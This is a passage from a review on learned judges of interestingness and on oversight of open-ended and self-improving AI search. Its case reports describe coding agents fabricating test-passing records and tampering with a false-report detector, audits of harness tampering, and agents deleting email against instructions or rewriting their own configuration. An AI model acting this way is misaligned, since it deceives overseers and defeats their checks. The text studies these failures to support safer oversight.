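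For images, the researchers searched for varied outputs from the generator Stable Diffusion. They used CLIP to score quality and DreamSim, a model trained on human judgements of similarity, to make the comparisons. In a blind survey, 50 people judged the evolved sets more varied in 66.7% of answers and the comparison sets more varied in 24.8%. They preferred the evolved sets by 58.4% to 31.9%.

People judged the images after the search, so this is good evidence that optimizing a learned measure of difference can produce variety that people notice. The comparison was fairly easy, since the other sets contained random images chosen only for high CLIP scores. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar method for robot tasks, in which the learned description matched human requirements much better than one learned without human feedback.

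### Choosing the next task

OMNI, the method of Zhang and colleagues, applies a learned judge to tasks instead of finished works. Its goal is to train an agent that keeps acquiring new skills. It chooses tasks in four steps:

1. Measure learning progress on each task by comparing the agent's recent success rate with a slower-moving average. A large change in either direction suggests that practice is having an effect or that the agent is forgetting.
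2. Give a language model a list of tasks the agent already does well, and ask which of the others people would find interesting to learn next.
3. Multiply the weight of every task that the model labels boring by 0.001.
4. Draw training tasks at random in proportion to their weights.

The third step has a large effect. If 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks have equal weights, the agent spends about 14% of its training on the interesting ones. With perfect labels, the filter raises this to more than 99%.

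Zhang and colleagues used these task counts in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, and added 1,023 tasks that the agent could never complete. The boring tasks were repeats such as "collect 7 wood". They also ran a test in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, many of them very hard. In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 proposed new tasks, while the other methods drew from random combinations of achievable conditions.

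| Method | Crafter: all tasks learned | Crafter: interesting tasks learned (of 15) | BabyAI: tasks learned | Kitchen: tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress only | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

An agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60% in the kitchen. OMNI's agent even learned more of the boring tasks in Crafter, probably because the skills overlap. Replacing the language model with the researchers' own labels made almost no difference.

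These results show that the model could recognize repetition, which is a narrow part of what people mean by interesting. It also handled synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", and tasks that combined two others. But the researchers had decided in advance that all of these tasks were boring. The kitchen result is even weaker evidence about interest, because GPT-4's tasks were also much easier to learn than the random combinations.

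### Inventing new tasks

A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), can write its own tasks and the simulated worlds they take place in. It starts with an archive of three task descriptions. The program picks an archived task at random, retrieves similar ones, and prompts a language model for a new task that is interesting and neither too easy nor too hard. The model then writes code for the world, the reward and a test of success. In a separate check, a model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the program discards the task if the model judges it uninteresting. An agent trains on the remaining tasks, and the archive records both successes and failures.

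In one run with training, the agent learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, while the check rejected only one task. Later tasks built on earlier ones. After the agent had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the program generated a bridge with both. When the agent failed an obstacle course, the program generated one with fewer obstacles.

Faldor and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the system, one without the archive and one without any request for interesting tasks. The full system produced significantly more varied tasks than either, measured by how widely embeddings of the tasks' descriptions and code spread over a grid. It also scored higher on a measure of progress that counts the solved tasks a language model rates as interesting. This result is partly circular, because the system had already used a language model to select interesting tasks.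 The researchers also asked 50 people whether the agent had completed its task, and 72.7% of answers agreed with the system. The survey did not ask whether the tasks were interesting.

Some of the variety looks modest. In a longer run without training, one group of tasks involved fetching objects and returning them to a place. These tasks differed in their surroundings, the number of objects and the time allowed. Faldor and colleagues call them interesting variations, although changing a number was what made a task boring in the Crafter experiment.

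### From interesting games to research ideas

By 2025 and 2026, researchers were using similar judges to steer AI systems that do science. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) compares several rewards for a system that proposes hypotheses and tests them on data. These include a language model's rating of how interesting a hypothesis is, and Bayesian surprise, which measures how much the evidence changes a model's belief in the hypothesis. Bayesian surprise correlated with what experts found surprising. Human ratings of interest were hard to collect reliably because what counts as interesting is so subjective.

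A reward for surprise depends on the result of a test, so a hypothesis can't earn it just by sounding striking. But flukes in the data may still earn it, much as static attracts an agent that seeks unpredictable observations.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses a novelty judge as a minimal criterion. An AI agent proposes training methods to reduce unwanted behaviour in a model, such as flattering users. In one experiment, the agent could test a proposal only if Claude Sonnet 5, with access to web search, rated its surprise above 60. This filter made the winning methods much more novel. They also reduced flattery more than the winning methods from an unfiltered run, and reduced power-seeking equally well.

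The novelty ratings came from a model judge, and the agent could resubmit rejected proposals without limit, so repeated attempts could exploit even occasional mistakes. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of unoriginal proposals, and its mistakes are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 such proposals will pass. Each rejection used up one of the agent's iterations, which limits this strategy but doesn't prevent it.

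### Do model judges agree with people?

Agreement between models and people varies greatly with the material. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and human annotators chose the same research proposal as more original about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with experts on ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The model agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed only 58% of the time. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that not every disagreement with an expert is a model error.

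The results for fiction are much worse. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared model and human ratings of human-written stories on 11 qualities. The Kendall rank correlation was above 0.30 only for elaboration. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.30 means the model and people put about 65% of story pairs in the same order. For surprise, the correlation was 0.01, which is no better than guessing. Surprise is close to what a model of interestingness should detect, so this is a serious weakness for any system that evolves stories with a model as judge.

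Some judges also favour writing by other models. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a Qwen model gave them an Elo rating of only 310, compared with 2,490 for reviews by GPT-5.2. With a gap that large, the judge should prefer the GPT-5.2 review practically every time. It agreed more with the experts on whether a review covered the expected papers, where the correlation was moderate.

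The bias depends on the judge. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) found that GPT-4o tended to score AI-written texts above human ones, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet was closer to human raters. A judge trained specifically for writing can also misjudge it. The judge in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) was trained on AI-written paragraphs edited by creative-writing students, and did not fully learn to reward better human writing. An evolutionary search could face the same problem if it produced something better than the judge's training examples.

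Even a judge that predicts the average opinion well may miss how much people differ. For mathematics problems, *A Matter of Interest* (2025) found that models' average ratings of interest accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. But the models generally did not reproduce the spread of opinion, so a search that followed their ratings might neglect problems that a minority finds fascinating. Picbreeder avoided this by letting each user follow a separate branch.

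Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a motto. Model judges matched the average human rating less well among responses of similar quality, and among those that people disagreed about. Some of the drop among responses of similar quality is unavoidable. If a judge's errors vary as much as quality does, its scores have a correlation of 0.71 with quality. If quality varies only a third as much and the errors stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.32. The drop still matters for a search, because most candidates in its later stages are likely to be similarly good.

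### Sameness across models

Bradley and colleagues suggested combining the judgements of several models, hoping that different models would have different blind spots. The *Artificial Hivemind* results cast some doubt on that hope, at least for writing. For each of 100 requests, Jiang and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 25 models and compared their embeddings. The average similarity between responses from the same model exceeded 0.8 for 79% of requests, on a scale where identical texts score 1. For responses from different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most responses compared time to a river.

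Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarities exaggerate the problem. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they should score higher than responses to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.1. Jiang and colleagues describe that figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

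The river appeared in 90.2% of the metaphors for time from 43 of the original models, and in 80.5% of those from 15 newer ones. But people have also compared time to a river since ancient times, and neither study has a reliable sample of human answers for comparison, so these results don't establish that models are less varied than people. They suggest that a group of language models may offer less variety than its size implies. If the models' judgements are as similar as their writing, a second model will often repeat the first one's mistakes.

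Schaeffer and colleagues also give an example of measured novelty growing faster than the number of ideas. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of the metaphors' embeddings, which estimates how many independent directions they vary in, rose from about 44 to 120. But when another language model sorted the metaphors by central idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The most common idea's share did fall, from 48% to about 35% of the metaphors that the model could classify. The model could not classify many of the new metaphors, so the count may have missed some ideas. Still, a search that rewarded spread in the embeddings would have counted this change in wording as a near-tripling of variety.

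### Can a search exploit a judge of interest?

A learned measure of interest can fail in the same way as a learned measure of quality, because both predict human judgement and a search can push either one beyond its training data. Zhang and colleagues warn that training a task generator to score well on a model of interestingness might eventually make the model's judgements unreliable, and they propose updating the model with human feedback.

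OMNI-EPIC does not optimize strongly against its judge. Its task generator isn't trained on the judge's verdicts, and a task only has to pass the judge's check, not score as highly as possible. The system's success is therefore weak evidence that the judge would stay reliable under a stronger search.

As in novelty search, the archive makes simple repetition harder to exploit, but here the comparison works only if the program retrieves the earlier task and the model recognizes the resemblance. OMNI's success with synonyms suggests that models can recognize a repeated task when it is simply reworded. It is less certain that the archive increases variety, because Faldor and colleagues measured variety with the same embedding model that registered such a large change in Schaeffer and colleagues' poet experiment.

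An archive offers little protection against a judge's bias that applies across subjects. A judge that favours fluent, model-like prose can favour it in a ghost story, then a sea story, then a courtroom drama. Each story is new compared with the archive, so the judge can keep rewarding the same kind of prose.

New comparisons made during the search can correct such errors, but only if the answers come from a better source than the judge. The gains from relearning on the robot arm depended on answers that were always right. In the image experiment, every new answer came from DreamSim, so relearning could bring the measure closer to DreamSim's judgements but could not correct DreamSim's mistakes. People could correct those mistakes by comparing images from the current archive, but only as fast as they can look at the images.

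## Case reports: unintended results from evolutionary and self-improving systems

Some of the clearest examples of searches going wrong came from researchers who were studying something else and had to work out why their results looked odd. For years they shared these stories mostly by word of mouth, because scientific papers rarely describe bugs or badly chosen scores.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes of unintended results from evolved robots, programs and digital organisms, drawn from 90 submissions to a call on the field's mailing lists. The accounts are first-hand, but the researchers describe them as a "greatest hits" collection. Sorting the cases by what the search exploited (a score, a simulator, a filter or a measure of difference) shows which failures depend on having a quality score.

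### Flaws in the score

In 1994 Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping that some would walk or crawl. Instead, the search produced tall, stiff creatures that gained speed by falling over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further. Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to fall before he started measuring.

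Correcting a scoring rule can create a new loophole. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced motionless towers that scored well just by being tall. Krcah then scored creatures by how high they lifted the block that had started closest to the ground. Some very tall creatures now scored almost ten times higher than before. As with the fooling images, the scores alone suggested success, but when Krcah watched the simulation, he saw a heavy "head" on a long pole tipping over, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air without a jump.

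GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving its code, favouring versions that pass more tests. The tests for one faulty sorting program checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted.

In another GenProg experiment, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. Many programs suddenly got perfect scores, but the researchers inspected them and found they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing, which raised the other programs' scores too. The researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the scores or forbidding certain actions.

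### Flaws in the simulator

A sensible score can mislead a search if the simulator miscalculates it. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft after they land on a carrier. The score rewarded low forces on the aircraft and pilot. Feldt expected a difficult search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

Feldt suspected the simulator and found an overflow error. A number stored in a fixed amount of memory may return to zero when it gets too large, as a car's mileage counter does. The evolved software braked so violently that the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. Feldt's experience led to early work on using evolutionary search to find software bugs.

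Nick Cheney and colleagues found a similar problem with soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used larger time steps when a robot had fewer cells. The search produced tiny robots that sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes made them vibrate quickly across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum size, changed how the time steps were calculated and added damping at the ground.

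Removing the quality score would not fix such bugs, because novelty search also rewards impossible movements until they stop being new.

### A filter in a world without a quality score

In some digital worlds, no formula ranks the organisms. Each organism is a small program that copies itself, sometimes with errors, and competes with others for memory or computing time. Programs that copy themselves faster become more common. The first time Tom Ray's world, Tierra, ran without crashing, parasites soon appeared. These were programs that lacked copying code and used their neighbours' code instead.

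Organisms in a similar world, Avida, also got past a researcher's check. Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with frequent mutations, separately from any increase in copying speed. After each mutation, the program paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, so Ofria expected speeds in the main world to stop rising.

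Copying speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the surviving organisms copied themselves quickly in the main world but did not appear to copy themselves in the test. Making the test more like the main world helped, but it still missed some faster organisms. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

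The filter deleted mutants that were fast during the test and kept those that were fast only outside it. The latter then left more offspring, so selection favoured organisms that the filter had wrongly kept. This required neither intention nor a quality score.

Avida rewards organisms that complete certain computing tasks by making them run faster. The case therefore doesn't show that pure novelty search, which does not reward copying speed, would have defeated the same filter. The closest equivalent is novelty search with a minimal criterion, which may accumulate candidates that meet the criterion but lack the property the criterion was designed to check.

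### Searches for variety

In one of the two collected cases from MAP-Elites, Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have many ways of walking, so that it could keep moving after losing a leg. They described each gait by the share of time that each foot touched the ground, and looked for the fastest gait of each kind. They assumed that the robot could not walk if none of its feet ever touched the ground. The search found such a gait anyway, and a video showed the robot walking upside down on its elbows.

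The researchers' measure recorded contact by the feet but not by other parts of the body. The search found a gait that fit this measure but not the researchers' idea of walking. Because the robot did move, Lehman and colleagues count the gait as a valid solution.

In the other case, researchers wanted a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They disabled the gripper and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. MAP-Elites found ways to hit the box that forced the gripper open, and the gripper then closed around the box. The arm could then carry the box to many positions. This defeated the purpose of disabling the gripper but produced the variety the researchers had asked for.

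Of the cases in the collection, these two come closest to showing a system exploit a measure of difference. Neither comes from pure novelty search or resembles the endless static that can score well when novelty is measured pixel by pixel.

An unplanned result can also be valuable. While breeding an alien face on Picbreeder, Stanley noticed that its eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. A few more choices produced a recognizable car, and the experience gave him the idea for novelty search.

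Lehman and colleagues also describe a failure that may be specific to searching for higher scores. When a search could evolve its own mutation rate, it tended to turn mutations off. Most mutations are harmful, so organisms without them do better in the short run, but they can no longer improve. The researchers note that this does not happen without pressure to improve the score immediately, citing an experiment with novelty search.

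### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, adapted the idea from the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes its code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so their system tests each change instead:

1. Pick an agent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Every archived agent has some chance of selection.
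2. Have the agent examine records of its past attempts at programming tasks, propose an improvement and add it to a copy of its own code.
3. Score the new agent on a set of programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, discard it.

The archive preserves variety, and the last step works as a minimal criterion, but the search still has a quality target because scores influence which agents reproduce. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real-world programming problems, compared with 20% for the original. A version that always modified the latest working agent, instead of choosing one from the archive, did worse. The best agent's line of descent included two drops in performance, so keeping only the top scorer could have ended that line.

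The reward hacking that Zhang and colleagues disclosed came from a separate experiment. The agents' language model sometimes generated false reports of using a tool, with invented results. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports that one agent produced a false record of passing tests and then relied on it in later work.

The researchers tried to evolve agents that did not make false reports, scoring them from 0 to 2. One agent partly solved the problem and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, but it had interfered with the detection of false reports instead of preventing them. The agents had been told not to tamper with the detection and could not see the checking code. Such hacking was more common when the code was visible.

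The archive recorded every agent's parent and every change to its code, so the researchers could trace the perfect score to the edit that produced it. It also kept the agent that had scored 1.67, whereas the search in SpecBench had discarded the real compiler. But these records did not prevent the hack. Somebody had to read the changes to find it, and choosing the final agent by score alone would have selected the one that cheated.

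### Reports from 2026

An outside audit suggests that the Darwin Gödel Machine's records contain more problems than its developers reported. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model to check published runs of five systems for changes that could distort results or break rules, such as those on access and record-keeping. The model flagged at least one problem in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and 73.6% of those of HyperAgents, a related system. Some problems from the first ten rounds remained in the final best agents, after 80 to 100 rounds.

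These figures don't mean that most rounds involved cheating, because the definition covers edits that didn't raise the score and the auditing model makes mistakes. In a test with planted edits, the model found 74.9% of the harmful ones but flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag at least one edit in about 48% of rounds with ten harmless edits, if it judged each independently. The real false-positive rate may be lower, because the planted harmless edits pursued the same apparent goals as the harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their own review, but they did not use this definition.

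Self-improvement doesn't always increase reward hacking. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a system rewrite a research agent's code for eight days. The agent could see one set of scores while it worked, but the system accepted only new versions that did better on hidden scores. It accepted seven of the 99 proposed versions.

The researchers then tested for reward hacking on a kind of task that had not been used in the selection. The agents had to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips, and the researchers checked whether the gains persisted when the code ran inside a larger program. The original agent's gains failed this check in 55% of 38 cases, compared with 32% for the final agent and 39% for one that engineers had developed over two years.

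Selecting on hidden scores may have helped, but the experiment had no comparison run with visible scores, and Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which changes caused the improvement. They measured the improvement along only one line of descent, and the drop from 55% to 32% is a difference of nine cases.

The final version also repaired a scoring script that crashed on every test case whenever one failed. The researchers note that it fixed the flaw instead of exploiting it. This is weak evidence of a general tendency to avoid cheating, because an agent has little to gain from a script that crashes.

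Reward hacking also occurs when experts supervise the search closely. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with language models. Over three months, users created more than 2,300 experiments, and reward hacks were a frequent problem. One program changed the meaning of "length" for a new type of list. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the scoring code, but a program can still return something that the code misreads.

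An automatic reviewer caught many common loopholes before the experiments began, but others appeared during the runs. The mathematicians checked score charts and pictures of the results for these, and often ran a short trial, fixed the problem and started again. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar routine for an AlphaEvolve search through about 2,500 designs for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers, who also encountered unintentional reward hacking, compared the score they were optimizing with results on separate data and investigated any gap before starting a larger run.

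Hacks need to be caught early because they can spread. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents. For example, suppose a search picks parents in proportion to their scores. If 99 honest programs score 1 each and a hacked one scores 99, the search will pick the hacked program half the time. In the paper's system, a separate AI agent inspects each program, and any program it flags cannot become a parent.

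### How common are these results?

Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprising results are common in digital evolution, but nobody counted the uneventful runs. The 90 submissions could have come from a few hundred experiments or many thousands. The researchers suggest a survey to find out how often surprises occur. Bäuerle and colleagues recorded every experiment, but they don't report how many contained a reward hack.

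In earlier work included as an appendix to *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues had agents repeatedly try to improve code for graphics chips and for algorithm problems. The visible score rose without better performance on the real task in 26.4% of cases after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100. This is much better evidence of frequency than anecdotes, although it applies only to those agents and tasks.

Nearly all of these cases involve a quality score, and none shows pure novelty search exploiting its own measure of difference. Novelty search may be harder to exploit, but far fewer researchers use it, so fewer stories about it would be collected anyway. Its failures may also be harder to notice. Feldt and the GenProg researchers became suspicious because near-perfect scores appeared too soon. Novelty search has no quality score that could look too good, and a strange result may look like what it is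 supposed to find.

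## Argument: is open-ended search harder to oversee?

Confusing a fault with a discovery matters little when a system evolves images, but it would matter much more in an open-ended system that writes software, proposes experiments or trains agents. Such systems are not yet in wide use, so the claim that they are harder to oversee rests mainly on argument.

### Three levels of incentive

A designer can mean several things by the "goal" of a search. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, separate three levels:

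- The *ideal objective* is what the designer actually wants, including the usually unstated wish to avoid harm.
- The *explicit incentives* are what the algorithm rewards.
- The *agent incentives* are the drives of the agents that the search produces, if those agents can themselves learn.

In goal-directed search, the first two levels are usually close together. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is often a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. A researcher who hopes to produce intelligence might imitate biological evolution and reward only survival and reproduction.

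Reward hacking is possible when the explicit incentives differ from the ideal objective. If the agent incentives differ from the explicit incentives, problems can appear later, when conditions change. For example, hunger helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, but it contributes to obesity where food is plentiful.

A search guided by indirect incentives is harder to steer because the designer does not specify the product. A classifier's designer can penalize a particular mistake, but the designer of an open-ended search can only change the conditions under which candidates compete, and the effects of that change develop over many generations. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this role to regulating an economy or deciding how to distribute research funds. They conclude that safety may be harder to achieve than in goal-directed search, but they don't measure the difference.

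The argument applies to some systems more than others. An evolved image has no drives, so a search for images involves only the first two levels. Goal-directed training can also produce agents with drives of their own, so the third level is not unique to open-ended search.

### Agents that outgrow their incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues also argue that it can be good for agents to diverge from the incentive that produced them. Humans, for example, can reason about where their desires came from and decide not to follow them. They use birth control, and they value justice, love and creativity for reasons other than having more children. A society that ruthlessly maximized reproduction would discard much of this as inefficient.

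They contrast this with the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical machine that is far more capable than people but whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might understand that its goal is trivial and still turn the planet's resources into paperclips. Much AI safety research tries to prevent such outcomes by giving a machine the right goal and keeping it on that goal. An agent that could question its goal might avoid the disaster in a different way.

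Human history is only one example of agents diverging from their original incentives, and the people judging whether it went well are the agents who diverged. Another kind of agent might replace its original incentive with something worse. Ecoffet and colleagues think a good outcome may be more likely if moral realism, the disputed view that some ethical claims are objectively true, is correct. Capable agents might then reach the same moral conclusions as people by reasoning. Even so, an agent that outgrows its incentives is harder to predict from them, so it could be difficult to oversee even if it turned out better than its designer planned.

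Animal breeding offers some evidence that people can reshape what an open-ended process has produced. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, and wolves eventually became dogs. Interventions in the wild have gone worse. People released cane toads in Australia to solve an existing problem, but the toads didn't solve it and caused ecological havoc. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees".

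The fox breeding probably worked and the toad release failed because the breeders decided which foxes reproduced, while nobody controlled the toads after their release. The open-endedness of biological evolution can't explain the difference, since evolution produced both animals. These cases suggest that containing and selecting the products of a search matters at least as much as how they arose, although a few well-known examples can't establish a general rule.

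### A definition of open-endedness

Judging whether open-ended systems are unpredictable requires a definition of open-endedness. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines it relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as images, programs or successive versions of an agent. The observer studies the first t artifacts and predicts artifact T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how bad the prediction is, and E denotes its average over random outcomes. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

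*Novelty:* for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

*Learnability:* for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition means that an observer who stops learning at time t will always encounter a later artifact that is harder to predict. The second means that studying more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict. A physics student who knows only Newton's mechanics, for example, would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but learning each theory would make the later ones easier to understand.

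A television showing random static fails the novelty condition because, once the observer has learned how the static is distributed, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, since watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. Novelty search can keep rewarding static, but a search that ends in static would not count as open-ended.

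A system can have a fixed goal and still meet the definition. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level, as open-ended within its narrow field. Its goal was always to win, but it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from. Language models trained on a fixed collection of data do not qualify, because an observer who could model the data would eventually stop being surprised.

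The answer also depends on the observer and the time span. One example is AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, so it was open-ended only over that period. A person reading ever more advanced encyclopedia articles may stop benefiting much sooner, once they forget the earlier articles that the later ones rely on.

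### Does unpredictability follow?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt this definition and argue that open-ended AI is inherently unpredictable. The novelty condition implies that later artifacts will be harder for any observer at time t to predict. Some of these artifacts could be dangerous, such as a discovery that helps someone make a biological weapon. They conclude that people can't reliably anticipate such harm.

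However, the novelty condition keeps t fixed, so it describes an overseer who stops looking at new artifacts. It does not determine how well an overseer who has studied every artifact so far can predict the next one. The table shows three possible formulas for the average loss that satisfy both conditions.

| Average loss | Artifact 11, after studying 10 | Artifact 101, after studying 100 | Artifact 1,000, after studying 100 |
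|---|---|---|---|
| log(T/t) | 0.095 | 0.010 | 2.3 |
| T − t | 1 | 1 | 900 |
| T² − t² | 21 | 201 | 990,000 |

For an overseer who keeps up, the next artifact becomes easier to predict under the first formula, stays equally hard under the second, and becomes harder under the third. The definition of open-endedness allows all three.

The last column shows the loss when people fall behind the system. Suppose the system produces 1,000 artifacts a day and people can study only 100, in order. The loss for the newest artifact grows by 900 every day under the second formula but stays at about 2.3 under the first, because the newest artifact's number is always ten times that of the last one studied. How much harder oversight becomes therefore depends on how fast the system produces artifacts and how much people can learn about new artifacts from old ones.

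Learnability also assumes a lot about people. Hughes and colleagues point out that a system stops being open-ended for human observers once they can no longer understand what it makes. It might still be open-ended for an AI with a better memory. The more serious risk may be a system that keeps producing capable artifacts after people have stopped learning from them, which is a failure of learnability rather than a consequence of novelty.

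One step in Sheth and colleagues' derivation does not hold in general. They assume that a lower loss means a higher predicted probability, and infer that an artifact with a higher average loss has a lower average probability. With the standard loss −log p, the assumption is true of any single prediction, but the inference can fail for averages. If an observer always gives one artifact a probability of 0.4, the average loss is 0.92. If the observer gives another artifact a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.01 the other half, the average loss is higher, at 2.36, but so is the average probability, at 0.455. Stating the argument in terms of loss alone easily fixes the mistake.

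A larger difficulty is that neither condition mentions harm. Nobody can predict the exact words of the next poem from a poetry program, but it is easy to predict that the poem will not injure anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. They add a measure of harm, where R_t(A) is the harm that an observer at time t expects from artifact A and ε is the acceptable limit. A safety certificate fails if, for some t < t′ < t*,

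R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε.

As written, the formula takes both estimates from the same observer at the same time, so this overseer already expects the later artifact to be too dangerous. The formula doesn't describe the worse case, in which the overseer expects little harm and is wrong. It also defines a failure without showing that one must occur.

A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. If a system's later products differ from the ones people tested in ways that affect safety, a single test before release becomes less informative over time. This is a good reason to keep testing, but it applies to any system that keeps changing after release, including one with a fixed goal.

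### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues also argue that open-ended exploration has a structural "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. Speed is how fast a system produces new artifacts, and safety includes keeping to constraints and avoiding harm.

Ecoffet and colleagues described a similar tension by imagining two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and what they may tell each other. The controlled society may never make the necessary discoveries, but the free one may also publish a new way to make weapons.

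Such conflicts are plausible whenever a resource is limited. If reviewers have 500 minutes a day, increasing output from 100 artifacts to 1,000 would cut the time they can spend checking each one from five minutes to 30 seconds.

But some systems could avoid the trade-off. If 900 of the 1,000 artifacts are near copies of earlier ones, a program could remove them before review. Reviewers would again have five minutes per artifact, and the system would produce as many new ones as before. A system faces a strict trade-off only once it has made all such improvements. Sheth and colleagues do not prove that this limit exists or measure where it would lie. They recommend choosing the balance by application, with more freedom for art and games than for medicine or robotics, and this advice does not depend on the triangle.

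The main example given is OpenClaw, an AI agent that gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days. Its public registry of add-ons, called skills, grew to more than 5,400 entries, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. This shows that software can spread faster than its security improves, but not that a search for novelty caused the vulnerabilities.

### Do the incidents involve open-ended search?

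Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed, and they call the incidents they cite "precursor dynamics". Most of these incidents involve little or no open-ended search.

An OpenClaw agent started deleting a user's email even though the user had told it to ask before acting. The software had dropped this instruction when it shortened the agent's working memory. The user could not stop the agent remotely. Sheth and colleagues describe the incident as a failure to retain an instruction, because the agent was still pursuing its assigned task.

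Another OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Two weeks passed before anyone noticed that its behaviour had changed. This case is closer to open-ended search because the changes could build on one another without an obvious end. But there is no mention in the account of an archive, selection among variants or a reward for novelty.

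MoltBook, a large online community of AI agents, may be the closest case. Its agents' behaviour drifted over time and responded to incentives. But drift alone doesn't show that the community's products keep becoming harder to predict or that observers keep learning from them, and Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness requires both.

These are good reasons to worry about agents that run for a long time, change their own instructions or interact in large numbers, but they are weak evidence about how much removing a goal would add to the risk. The stronger evidence comes from research systems such as Avida, where organisms got past Ofria's filter even though the system had no formula for quality.

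### Predictability, records and fault-finding

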